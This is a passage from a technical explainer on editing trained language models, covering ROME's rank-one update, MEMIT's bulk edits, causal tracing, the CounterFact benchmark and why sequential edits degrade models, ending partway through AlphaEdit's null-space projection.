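# Model editing of neural networks: updating knowledge, probing for bias and erasing concepts

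## What it means to edit a trained model

Model editing means giving a trained neural network one chosen property while keeping its others, without retraining it from scratch. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights, and whatever such a model can state without looking it up comes from them. After training, the weights stay the same, even when facts the model learned change.

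One reason to edit a model is that its facts are outdated. A model may also favour one group of people, for instance by scoring men above equally qualified women in job applications, or its internal calculations may contain an attribute, such as gender or religion, that a decision ought not to use. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) explain why the obvious remedy, correcting the training data and retraining, is impractical for a small number of facts. Someone has to find every passage that states the old facts in a huge body of unstructured text, training from scratch costs too much, and the retrained model would be only about as accurate on the new facts as on the average fact.

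Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Editable Neural Networks* that a single prediction in most networks depends on all the weights, so changing them to correct one answer can spoil others. A lookup table that overrides the network's known mistakes avoids this problem, but it fails when a user words the question differently.

### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called the representation, or activation, at that layer.

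Each layer updates the representations in two steps. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, with $h_{\ell-1}$ for the representations that leave the previous layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}(h'_\ell)$$

The first step, attention, moves information between positions. When the input is "The chief executive of Apple is", attention can carry what the network has computed at "Apple" to the last position, where the network predicts the next token. The second step, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately:

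$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The weight matrix $W_1$ turns the representation into a much longer vector, the simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry (in the original transformer it sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length. The terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant vectors. Newer models use variants of this block.

Both steps add their result to the representation instead of replacing it, so the representation at any layer is the starting vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. An editor can therefore change a single contribution to that sum. Research on transformer internals links the feed-forward blocks in particular to recalling facts, which is why ROME, a widely used method for rewriting a single fact, changes $W_2$ in one layer.

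### The editing objective

Nearly every editing method, whatever it edits, seeks a compromise of this form:

$$\min_{\theta'} \; L_{\text{target}}(\theta') + \lambda\, D_{\text{elsewhere}}(\theta', \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original network and $\theta'$ for the edited one. $L_{\text{target}}$ is the error on the behaviour the editor wants, $D_{\text{elsewhere}}$ measures how far the edited network departs from the original where it should not, and $\lambda$ sets the price of such departures. The version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, take as their starting point applies to a single weight matrix $W$ and a change $\Delta$ to it:

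$$\min_\Delta \; \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \beta\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the matrix's input vectors for the facts to be edited, and $V_1$ contains the desired outputs. $K_0$ and $V_0$ contain the inputs and outputs for the facts to be preserved, and $\beta$ serves the same purpose as $\lambda$.

Some methods replace the penalty with a hard limit. Zhu and colleagues trained only on the new facts and capped how far the weights could move, because checking all the other facts at every step would have taken too much computation. The model barely learned the new facts when the cap was very tight, and its accuracy on the others fell almost to zero when the cap was very loose. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) limited the change in the model's predictions instead, arguing in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* that networks are so nonlinear that a tiny shift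 in the weights can alter the output for many inputs.

Someone has to choose which inputs count as "elsewhere", because no one can compare two networks on every possible input and the penalty covers only a sample. Liu and colleagues use general Wikipedia text to estimate what to protect. They argue that existing methods are wrong to protect all of it equally, and they give the strictest protection to the directions along which the model's internal vectors vary most. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), the penalty covers a few other subjects of the same relation, so that an edit to one country's capital doesn't change other capitals. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the example of a change of US president. It lists the first lady among the facts that must also change, and the country's capital,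 currency and language among those that must stay the same.

These choices are reasonable, but they would produce different models. Sometimes no choice is clearly right. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) asks where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. There are several candidates and little reason to prefer one, so nobody can specify the correct answer for the edited model. Debiasing raises the same problem. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) describes debiasing that enforces parity between groups so broadly that "mom" and "dad" become biologically equivalent. The user has to decide which differences between the sexes are stereotypes and which are facts worth keeping before the optimisation starts.

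### Three families, lasting and temporary

The first family of methods writes facts into the weights. De Cao and colleagues edited a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it answered "Windhoek", even when they reworded the question, and its answers to the other questions they show stayed the same.

Concept erasure removes an attribute altogether. For example, if a network guesses people's professions from short biographies, an erasure method changes the network's representations so that a predictor can no longer recover a person's gender from them, while otherwise altering them as little as possible. Related methods stop an image generator from drawing a given object or style.

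In a counterfactual bias probe, the researcher changes one attribute and observes the output. The researcher can change the input, as in résumé tests that swap the applicant's name, or intervene inside the network by altering the part of a representation that encodes gender and then running the remaining layers. If the applicant's score changes and the intervention disturbed nothing else, the score depends on that attribute.

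An edit that updates the capital of Namibia or erases gender is meant to last. It has to hold for every input the network will meet, and its side effects accumulate in a system that people use. To probe for bias, by contrast, a researcher makes a change for one run, compares the outputs with and without it, and then discards the change. Such temporary changes mostly act on activations, as De Cao and colleagues noted of the interpretability research of their day, whereas fact editing mostly acts on weights. But erasure often acts on representations and is still permanent if the operator leaves the transformation in place. As Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Editing Large Language Models*, researchers using the usual benchmark for fact editing make one edit, test it and roll it back before making the next, so edits meant to last are often tested in a way that suits temporary ones.

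### Measuring an edit on one example

John Ternus succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple on 1 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *John Ternus succeeds Tim Cook as Apple CEO* (2026). A model trained earlier would still name Cook. Suppose someone edits it with the prompt "The chief executive of Apple is" and the new answer "John Ternus". Four measures describe how well the edit went.

| Measure | What it tests | Example question | Correct answer |
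|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The prompt used for the edit | The chief executive of Apple is … | John Ternus |
| Generality | The same question reworded | Who runs Apple? | John Ternus |
| Locality | Questions the edit should not touch | Who became chief executive of Apple in 2011? | Tim Cook, as before |
| Portability | Inferences that use the new fact | In what year did Apple's chief executive join the company? | 2001 (for Cook it was 1998) |

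Each score is an average over many questions. If $f$ is the original model, $f'$ the edited one and $y^*$ the new answer, then generality is the share of rewordings $x$ for which $f'(x) = y^*$, and locality is the share of unrelated questions for which $f'(x) = f(x)$. Locality therefore measures whether answers stay the same, regardless of whether they are correct. If the original model wrongly dated Cook's appointment to 2010, the edited model would have to repeat the mistake to keep a perfect score. De Cao and colleagues defend this definition because a company may have tested and analysed a model's existing predictions at length and want them left alone.

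Portability came later than the other three measures. Yao and colleagues introduced it because rewordings change only a few words and reveal little about whether a model can use the new fact. They test it by using another name for the subject, reversing the question ("Which company does John Ternus run?") and asking questions that take one step of inference from the new fact. The tests in *EAMET* (2025) are similar. The measures can overlap, since a question that uses another name for Apple could also count as a rewording. Their names also vary. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Caciolai and colleagues, 2023) lists "efficacy" as another name for reliability, "specificity" for locality and "paraphrase" for generality.

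In the Apple case, the question "What is Tim Cook's position at Apple?" also doesn't fit well under any heading. Cook stayed at Apple as executive chairman, so the right answer has changed, and a locality test that rewards the old answer is wrong. A portability test would also be unfair, because the edit contains no information about his new role.

### Finetuning, prompting and retrieval

Ordinary finetuning continues training a model on new examples. It minimises only the first term of the editing objective. Prompting puts the new fact in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. Yao and colleagues compared both with purpose-built editing methods on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, using CounterFact, a standard collection of factual edits.

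| Approach | Reliability (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning one layer | 99.9 | 97.5 | 1.0 |
| Prompting with the new fact and worked examples | 99.6 | 72.7 | 35.6 |
| Stored edits with a classifier (SERAC) | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Rewriting one weight matrix (ROME) | 99.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Finetuning taught the model the new answer but ruined its answers to neighbouring questions. It preserved only 1 percent of those answers when the researchers trained a single layer on the edit alone, though the same procedure preserved 37 percent on a different dataset, zsRE. Prompting scores badly on locality because the added text also affects answers to unrelated questions. But it outperformed the other methods when the model had to reason with the new fact. The prompted model answered 55 percent of one-step inferences correctly, compared with 51 percent for ROME and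 1 percent for finetuning.

Retrieval limits the damage from prompting by fetching a document only when a question requires it. SERAC does something similar with edits, which it stores outside the network. A classifier checks whether a question concerns one of them, and if so, a second model answers. Many researchers count this as editing even though the original weights never change. SERAC got only 6 percent of the one-step inferences right.

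Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that retrieval leaves the old fact in the model's weights. That fact can conflict with the retrieved document. Zhu and colleagues describe such a conflict in a transformer with a separate store of facts, where replacing an entry in the store worked poorly when the weights still held the old version. Retrieval is still probably the simpler way to update a single fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive. But it can't remove gender from a representation, because it only adds documents to the input.

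### Early history

Concept removal is the older line of work. Earlier language systems assigned each word a fixed vector, called a word embedding. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and co-workers reduced gender bias in word embeddings by removing a gender direction from them.

Mazzia and colleagues trace knowledge editing to Sinitsin and colleagues, who worked on image classification and machine translation. Their approach prepares a network for editing during its training. They repeatedly simulate an edit of a few steps and penalise the network if the edit fails or disturbs other predictions. On CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, the best simple editor shifted a normally trained classifier's test error by 1.77 percentage points per edit. Preparing the classifier reduced this shift to 0.86 points and left its error before any edit almost unchanged at 6.3 percent. A tenfold heavier penalty on side effects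 reduced the shift to 0.65 points but raised the error before any edit to 7.2 percent. The approach requires control over the original training, which few users of a large language model have.

Later in 2020, Zhu and colleagues extended model editing to facts in language models. In their example, a model may attribute the marathon world record to Eliud Kipchoge long after someone else has broken it. De Cao and colleagues then trained a second network to make the edits. It takes the question, the old answer, the new answer and the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights to make the new answer more likely), and outputs a change to the weights. The original model needs no special preparation. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) also claims this advantage for its own trained editor.

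De Cao and colleagues tested their editor on fairly small models. When Yao and colleagues tried it on GPT-J, it produced the requested CounterFact answer for only 13 percent of edits. Its locality was 94 percent, but an editor can easily score that high by changing very little.

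## Rewriting one fact in the weights: ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) calculates the change to the weights with a formula, whereas De Cao and colleagues used a trained editor. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) demonstrated ROME by editing GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A false fact suits such a test because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, so any sign of it probably comes from the edit.

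The researchers supplied one statement, "Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Rome", and changed one matrix in one layer of the model. Given the start of a sentence about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model continued with a train to Rome. It completed "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with the Vatican. Neither prompt mentions Rome, so the edit had done more than make the model repeat the supplied sentence.

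### Causal tracing

An editor first has to choose which matrix to change. Meng and colleagues looked for the activations that carry the fact, using a procedure they named causal tracing. It descends from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the paths by which a cause has its effect. For the Eiffel Tower, it takes three kinds of run:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" as usual. The researchers save every activation and note the probability of "Paris".
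2. The model reads the same prompt, but the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The probability of "Paris" drops, because the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. The researchers repeat the noisy run and overwrite a single activation, at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

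If the probability of "Paris" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the answer. The size of the recovery is the tracing effect:

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise},\ h_{t,\ell}\text{ restored}) - P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise})$$

Repeating the last run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information is.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, already knew. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. The last token of the prompt stood out in the late layers, as expected, since the model predicts the next word from there. The last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example) also stood out, in the early and middle layers, where the model has not yet processed "is located in". Restoring the best single activation at that token for each fact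 brought the probability back to 19.5 percent on average. Restoring the same layer for every fact brought it to at most 15.0 percent, at about layer 15, because the best layer varies from fact to fact.

To find which part of a layer was responsible, they restored the contributions of feed-forward blocks and attention separately, ten layers at a time. The feed-forward contributions mattered most at the subject's last token, around layer 17, and attention mattered most at the end of the prompt, around layer 32. They then restored activations at the subject's last token while keeping the feed-forward blocks there in their noisy state. This had little effect in the lowest layers but still worked in higher ones. The middle feed-forward blocks therefore seem to turn a representation of the name "Eiffel Tower" into information about the tower, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

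Some facts don't fit the average pattern. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. But the general pattern also appeared in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found the strongest effects at the subject's last token in three newer models, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3, although it traced general rules instead of single facts.

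### Feed-forward blocks as a store of keys and values

ROME treats the feed-forward block as a kind of memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had proposed this view. Without the constant terms, the block's formula is a sum over its internal units:

$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(a_i \cdot h)\, b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$ and $b_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$. Each $a_i$ acts as a key that responds to certain inputs, and $b_i$ is the value the block adds when that key responds.

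Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. They found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers often responded to a particular last word, and keys in the upper layers to a topic, such as television shows. But a fact doesn't generally correspond to one unit. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it.

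Meng and colleagues therefore used a different version of the idea in ROME. The key is the whole vector $k = \sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ that enters the second matrix, and the value is the whole vector that comes out. If we write $W$ for $W_2$, multiplying the key by $W$ gives the value, $Wk = v$. A single matrix can store many such pairs. It can return all the values exactly if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Once the number of keys exceeds their dimension, the matrix can generally only approximate the values.

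### Obtaining the key and the value

For the Eiffel Tower edit, the key $k$ should represent the tower in any context. The preceding words affect the activations, so Meng and colleagues put each of about fifty short random texts, generated by the model, in front of the name. They recorded the vector entering $W$ at the token "Tower" in the chosen layer each time and averaged these vectors to get $k$.

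The value takes more work, because no one knows in advance which vector means "is in Rome". The researchers found one by gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. They replaced the block's output at "Tower" with a trial vector $z$, ran the remaining layers, and adjusted $z$ to make "Rome" more likely:

$$v = \arg\min_z \; \Big[ -\log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big) \Big]$$

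The prompt $p$ is about the tower's location, and $p'$ is "Eiffel Tower is a". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions after $p'$ have moved from the original ones, so the second term penalises a vector that makes the model place the tower in Rome but no longer identify it as a tower. *But is it really in Rome*, a blog post that tests ROME, explains that the model hasn't yet processed the question when it reaches "Tower". The block therefore has to supply many properties of the tower at once, and the new value replaces that whole output.

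The weights haven't changed at this point. The search has only produced the vector that $W$ should return for $k$.

### The rank-one update

The remaining task is to find a new matrix $\hat W = W + \Delta$ that maps $k$ exactly to $v$ and otherwise behaves as much like $W$ as possible. Compared with the general editing objective, ROME makes the target an exact requirement and minimises only the disturbance elsewhere. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that ordinary text produces. The change in the outputs for those keys is $\Delta K$, so the problem is:

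$$\min_\Delta \; \tfrac12\|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W+\Delta)k = v$$

Let $C = KK^\top$, the sum of the outer products $k_i k_i^\top$ of the ordinary keys. A vector of multipliers $\Lambda$ enforces the constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

$$\Delta C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top .$$

Substituting this into the constraint gives $Wk + \Lambda\,(k^\top C^{-1}k) = v$. Solving for $\Lambda$ completes the update:

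$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The numerator multiplies a column vector by a row vector, so the change has rank one, which gives the method its name. Every column of the change is a multiple of $v - Wk$, the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix currently returns. Nobody has a list of all the keys from a model's training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. They need to do this only once per layer.

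A two-dimensional case shows what $C$ does. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and ordinary text has produced the key $(1,0)$ four times and the key $(0,1)$ once. Then $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The edit should map $k = (1,1)$ to $v = (2,0)$. The ingredients are

$$v - Wk = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k = \begin{pmatrix}0.25\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25,$$

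and the new matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\\-0.25&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.8\\-0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

It maps $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$, as required. The output for the common key $(1,0)$ moves to $(1.2,-0.2)$, a shift of about 0.28. The output for the rarer key $(0,1)$ moves from $(0,1)$ to $(0.8,0.2)$, a shift of about 1.13.

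The output for the common key shifts less because multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the update along directions that ordinary keys use heavily. The output for another key $q$ shifts by $v - Wk$ times the factor $k^\top C^{-1}q \,/\, k^\top C^{-1}k$. An update that ignored $C$ would shift the outputs for both keys in the example by about 0.71, and the squared shifts over the five ordinary keys would total 2.5, against 1.6 with the $C$-weighted update. ROME's update reduces this total but shifts the output for the rare key more than the unweighted update would. The protection is therefore only statistical, and a subject whose keys point in directions that seldom occur in Wikipedia gets less of it.

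### MEMIT and edits in bulk

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Someone who wants more can apply it repeatedly, but on GPT-J its performance began to decline by 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands of facts together. It drops the requirement that each new key must map exactly to its value and minimises the squared errors on old and new facts together. This is the objective given earlier for a single weight matrix, with $\beta = 1$, the old keys in $K_0$, and the new keys and values in $K_1$ and $V_1$. If $R = V_1 - WK_1$ collects the errors that the old matrix makes on the new facts, and $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$, setting the derivative to zero gives

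$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

In practice, $C_0$ is again estimated from sampled text, then multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the old facts count. The researchers typically set $\lambda$ to 15,000.

In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, this formula maps $(1,1)$ to about $(1.56, 0.44)$, which is 56 percent of the way to the target $(2,0)$. It shifts the outputs for the other keys by 0.16 and 0.63, less than ROME does. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as versions of one objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT includes it in a least-squares sum. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate weight on each part of the objective. The solution approaches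 ROME's as the weight on the new facts grows without limit, and approaches that of AlphaEdit, a later method for long series of edits, as the weight on the old facts grows without limit.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. Tracing on GPT-J pointed to the feed-forward blocks in layers 3 to 8. Each block adds its output to the same running sum, so each can supply part of the change. For every fact, gradient descent finds the representation that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. The algorithm then adjusts layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current representation and this target. It recomputes the activations, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to all the layers above it, then adjusts layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. Meng and colleagues spread the update because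 earlier work had found that smaller changes to the weights made edits more robust.

### CounterFact and the original results

It was hard to tell from existing tests whether a model had learned a new fact or only learned to repeat a sentence, so the ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a test built from 21,919 false statements. A typical record has two rewordings of the statement, ten prompts about similar subjects that the edit should not affect, and three prompts for longer text. After the Eiffel Tower edit, for example, the model should give directions to the tower in Rome but still place the Louvre in Paris.

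The main scores measure how often the right one of two answers is more probable. The false answer should be more probable than the true one for the edit prompt and its rewordings, but not for prompts about similar subjects. This standard is more lenient than requiring the model to produce the right answer, which can be the more probable of the two and still be improbable. The results for single edits to GPT-2 XL were as follows, with the harmonic mean of the three scores in the last column.

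| Method | Edit prompt (%) | Rewordings (%) | Similar subjects (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Finetuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Trained editor (MEND) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The other methods either failed on rewordings or spread the new answer to similar subjects, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers also compared text produced after ROME and after capped finetuning, across 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

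The MEMIT researchers later inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J.

| Method | Edit prompt (%) | Rewordings (%) | Similar subjects (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Finetuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| Trained editor (MEND) | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT, all at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

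ROME's scores near 50 percent are about what guessing would produce. MEND kept its high score on similar subjects by leaving the model almost unchanged, and the finetuned model could no longer write normal text. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours. On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, MEMIT raised the share of edit prompts that GPT-J answered correctly from 26 to 97 percent. But for very small numbers of edits, ROME still handled rewordings better, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint.

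These were strong results for 2022, on models that are now small and old. They somewhat overstate how well the edits work, because CounterFact's rewordings still name the subject. ROME writes to the key for "Eiffel Tower", so the new value appears only when something in the prompt produces a similar key. When *But is it really in Rome* tested the edited fact in reverse, without naming the tower, the model talked about the Colosseum as an unedited model would. Asked about Paris, it still placed the tower there. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the edits work in one direction and that the reverse direction needs a second edit. Harder tests require several steps of inference from the new fact.

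An edit can also change a model's output about unrelated subjects. The same post cites a project that edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome".

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's design assumes that an editor should change a fact where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues also used editing results as evidence of where facts are stored, by trying ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with the best results on rewordings at layer 18. This roughly matched the tracing map, and they took the match as confirmation that the middle feed-forward blocks store facts.

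*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, instead of on average, for 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 worked no better for facts that tracing placed near that layer, although they should have if location mattered. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

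Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent. ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects failures at the last layer, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But they also got similar results with finetuning, with scores for rewordings and similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL and with zsRE.

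They also looked for a kind of edit whose success tracing would predict better. Tracing barely predicted success at erasing a fact or strengthening it, though knowing where the fact is should presumably help with both. The link was strongest when they added noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did.

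These results undermine the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. Tracing may still be right about where the information is, and Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. Puzzlingly, ROME also works at layers where the fact apparently isn't stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the running sum. Meng and colleagues had proposed that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store a given fact equally well, which is consistent with edits working across the middle layers. But ROME also changed facts from layers well outside the middle, which the tracing results gave no reason to expect.

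Hase and colleagues thank Kevin Meng and David Bau, two of ROME's creators, for discussing the methods and conclusions. ROME's project page, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, still presents successful edits as confirming the storage hypothesis and doesn't address the objection.

Later work has also weakened that reverse argument. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention steps). An earlier method had identified 16 heads as the place where the model represents truth. With that method's own simple edits, those heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to the results of finetuning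 all the model's attention layers. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. This experiment concerns attention and truthfulness, not facts in feed-forward blocks, but it shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited part is where the model represents something.

Later work on facts mostly supports Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters and that tracing is an unreliable guide to it. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used an improved version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of three models. A single well-chosen layer per dataset did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. The single layer did worst on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts. On that dataset, it scored 83 percent with GPT-2 XL, compared with 89 percent for the best layer per fact and 69 percent for the layer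 chosen by tracing.

The agreement between tracing and the best layers to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Averaged over facts, the layers that tracing favoured were almost exactly the best ones to edit in LLaDA (a rank correlation of 0.98). The match was much weaker in Dream (0.33), where edits worked well across a wider range of layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a trained editor on Gemma3 and compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers. The traced layers scored higher on reliability, generality and locality, but by less than half a percentage point. They scored four points higher on a finer test of generality and two points lower on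 a finer test of locality.

Other ways of locating facts may be more useful. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained only the components that look up facts, which they identified by analysing the model's mechanism. On sports facts and CounterFact, the resulting edits were more robust to changes in question format, had fewer side effects, and were harder to undo by retraining. Hase and colleagues measured mainly whether an edit succeeded, and edits at many locations can succeed, but location may matter more for how deep and durable the change is.

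Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) ran it on six versions of three models to select layers for MEMIT, and found that finetuning Qwen3 to follow instructions moved the peak from layer 8 to layer 14, so a layer chosen for one version of a model may not suit another. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced facts in Gemma-2-2B and settled on layers 3 to 10, but also ran MEMIT on the same 1,000 CounterFact records at eight candidate ranges of layers. Comparing ranges directly like this is a safer way to choose, because tracing predicts the best layer poorly.

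## Making thousands of edits in sequence

MEMIT can write 10,000 facts at once, but facts change a few at a time, so keeping a model current means editing the same weights repeatedly. Most editing methods soon fail when used this way. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, gave the new answers as zsRE edits accumulated.

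| Edits made | MEND (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| 10 | 0 | 73 | 74 | 83 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 75 | 83 |
| 500 | 0 | 2 | 71 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

### Why later edits undo earlier ones

The two-dimensional example of ROME shows how an editor forgets. The first edit there mapped the key $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$. Suppose a second edit should map the key $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$. ROME's formula gives

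$$\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.8\\-0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}1.2&0\\-0.2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix returns the second fact's value exactly, but it now maps $(1,1)$ to $(1.2, 1.8)$, which is closer to the unedited output $(1,1)$ than to the value the first edit wrote. A matrix with rows $(2,0)$ and $(-2,2)$ would return both values exactly. ROME doesn't find it because its penalty covers only keys from ordinary text, not the key from the first edit. MEMIT has the same problem when applied repeatedly.

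General ability declines for a related reason. Each update also slightly shifts the outputs for ordinary keys, and the penalty doesn't account for shifts from earlier updates, so they add up. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any in training. The editor also computes each new key and target using the already damaged model, so earlier errors cause new ones.

Ren and colleagues used ROME to edit DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its average score on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 53.5 percent before editing to 50.7 percent after ten edits and zero after 100.

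### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and co-workers published in 2025, replaces the penalty on disturbing ordinary keys with a prohibition. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to preserve, their null space contains every direction at right angles to all of them. A matrix $P$ that projects onto this space satisfies $PK_0 = 0$, so for any change $\Delta$

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 .$$

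The outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly the same. Suppose ordinary text used only the key $(1,0)$. Then $P = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, and the smallest projected change that maps $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$ produces the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. This matrix still maps $(1,0)$ to itself, whereas ROME's update did not.

The full update also protects earlier edits. With $r_t$ for the output that edit $t$ still lacks and $K_{1:t}$ for the keys of all edits so far, it is

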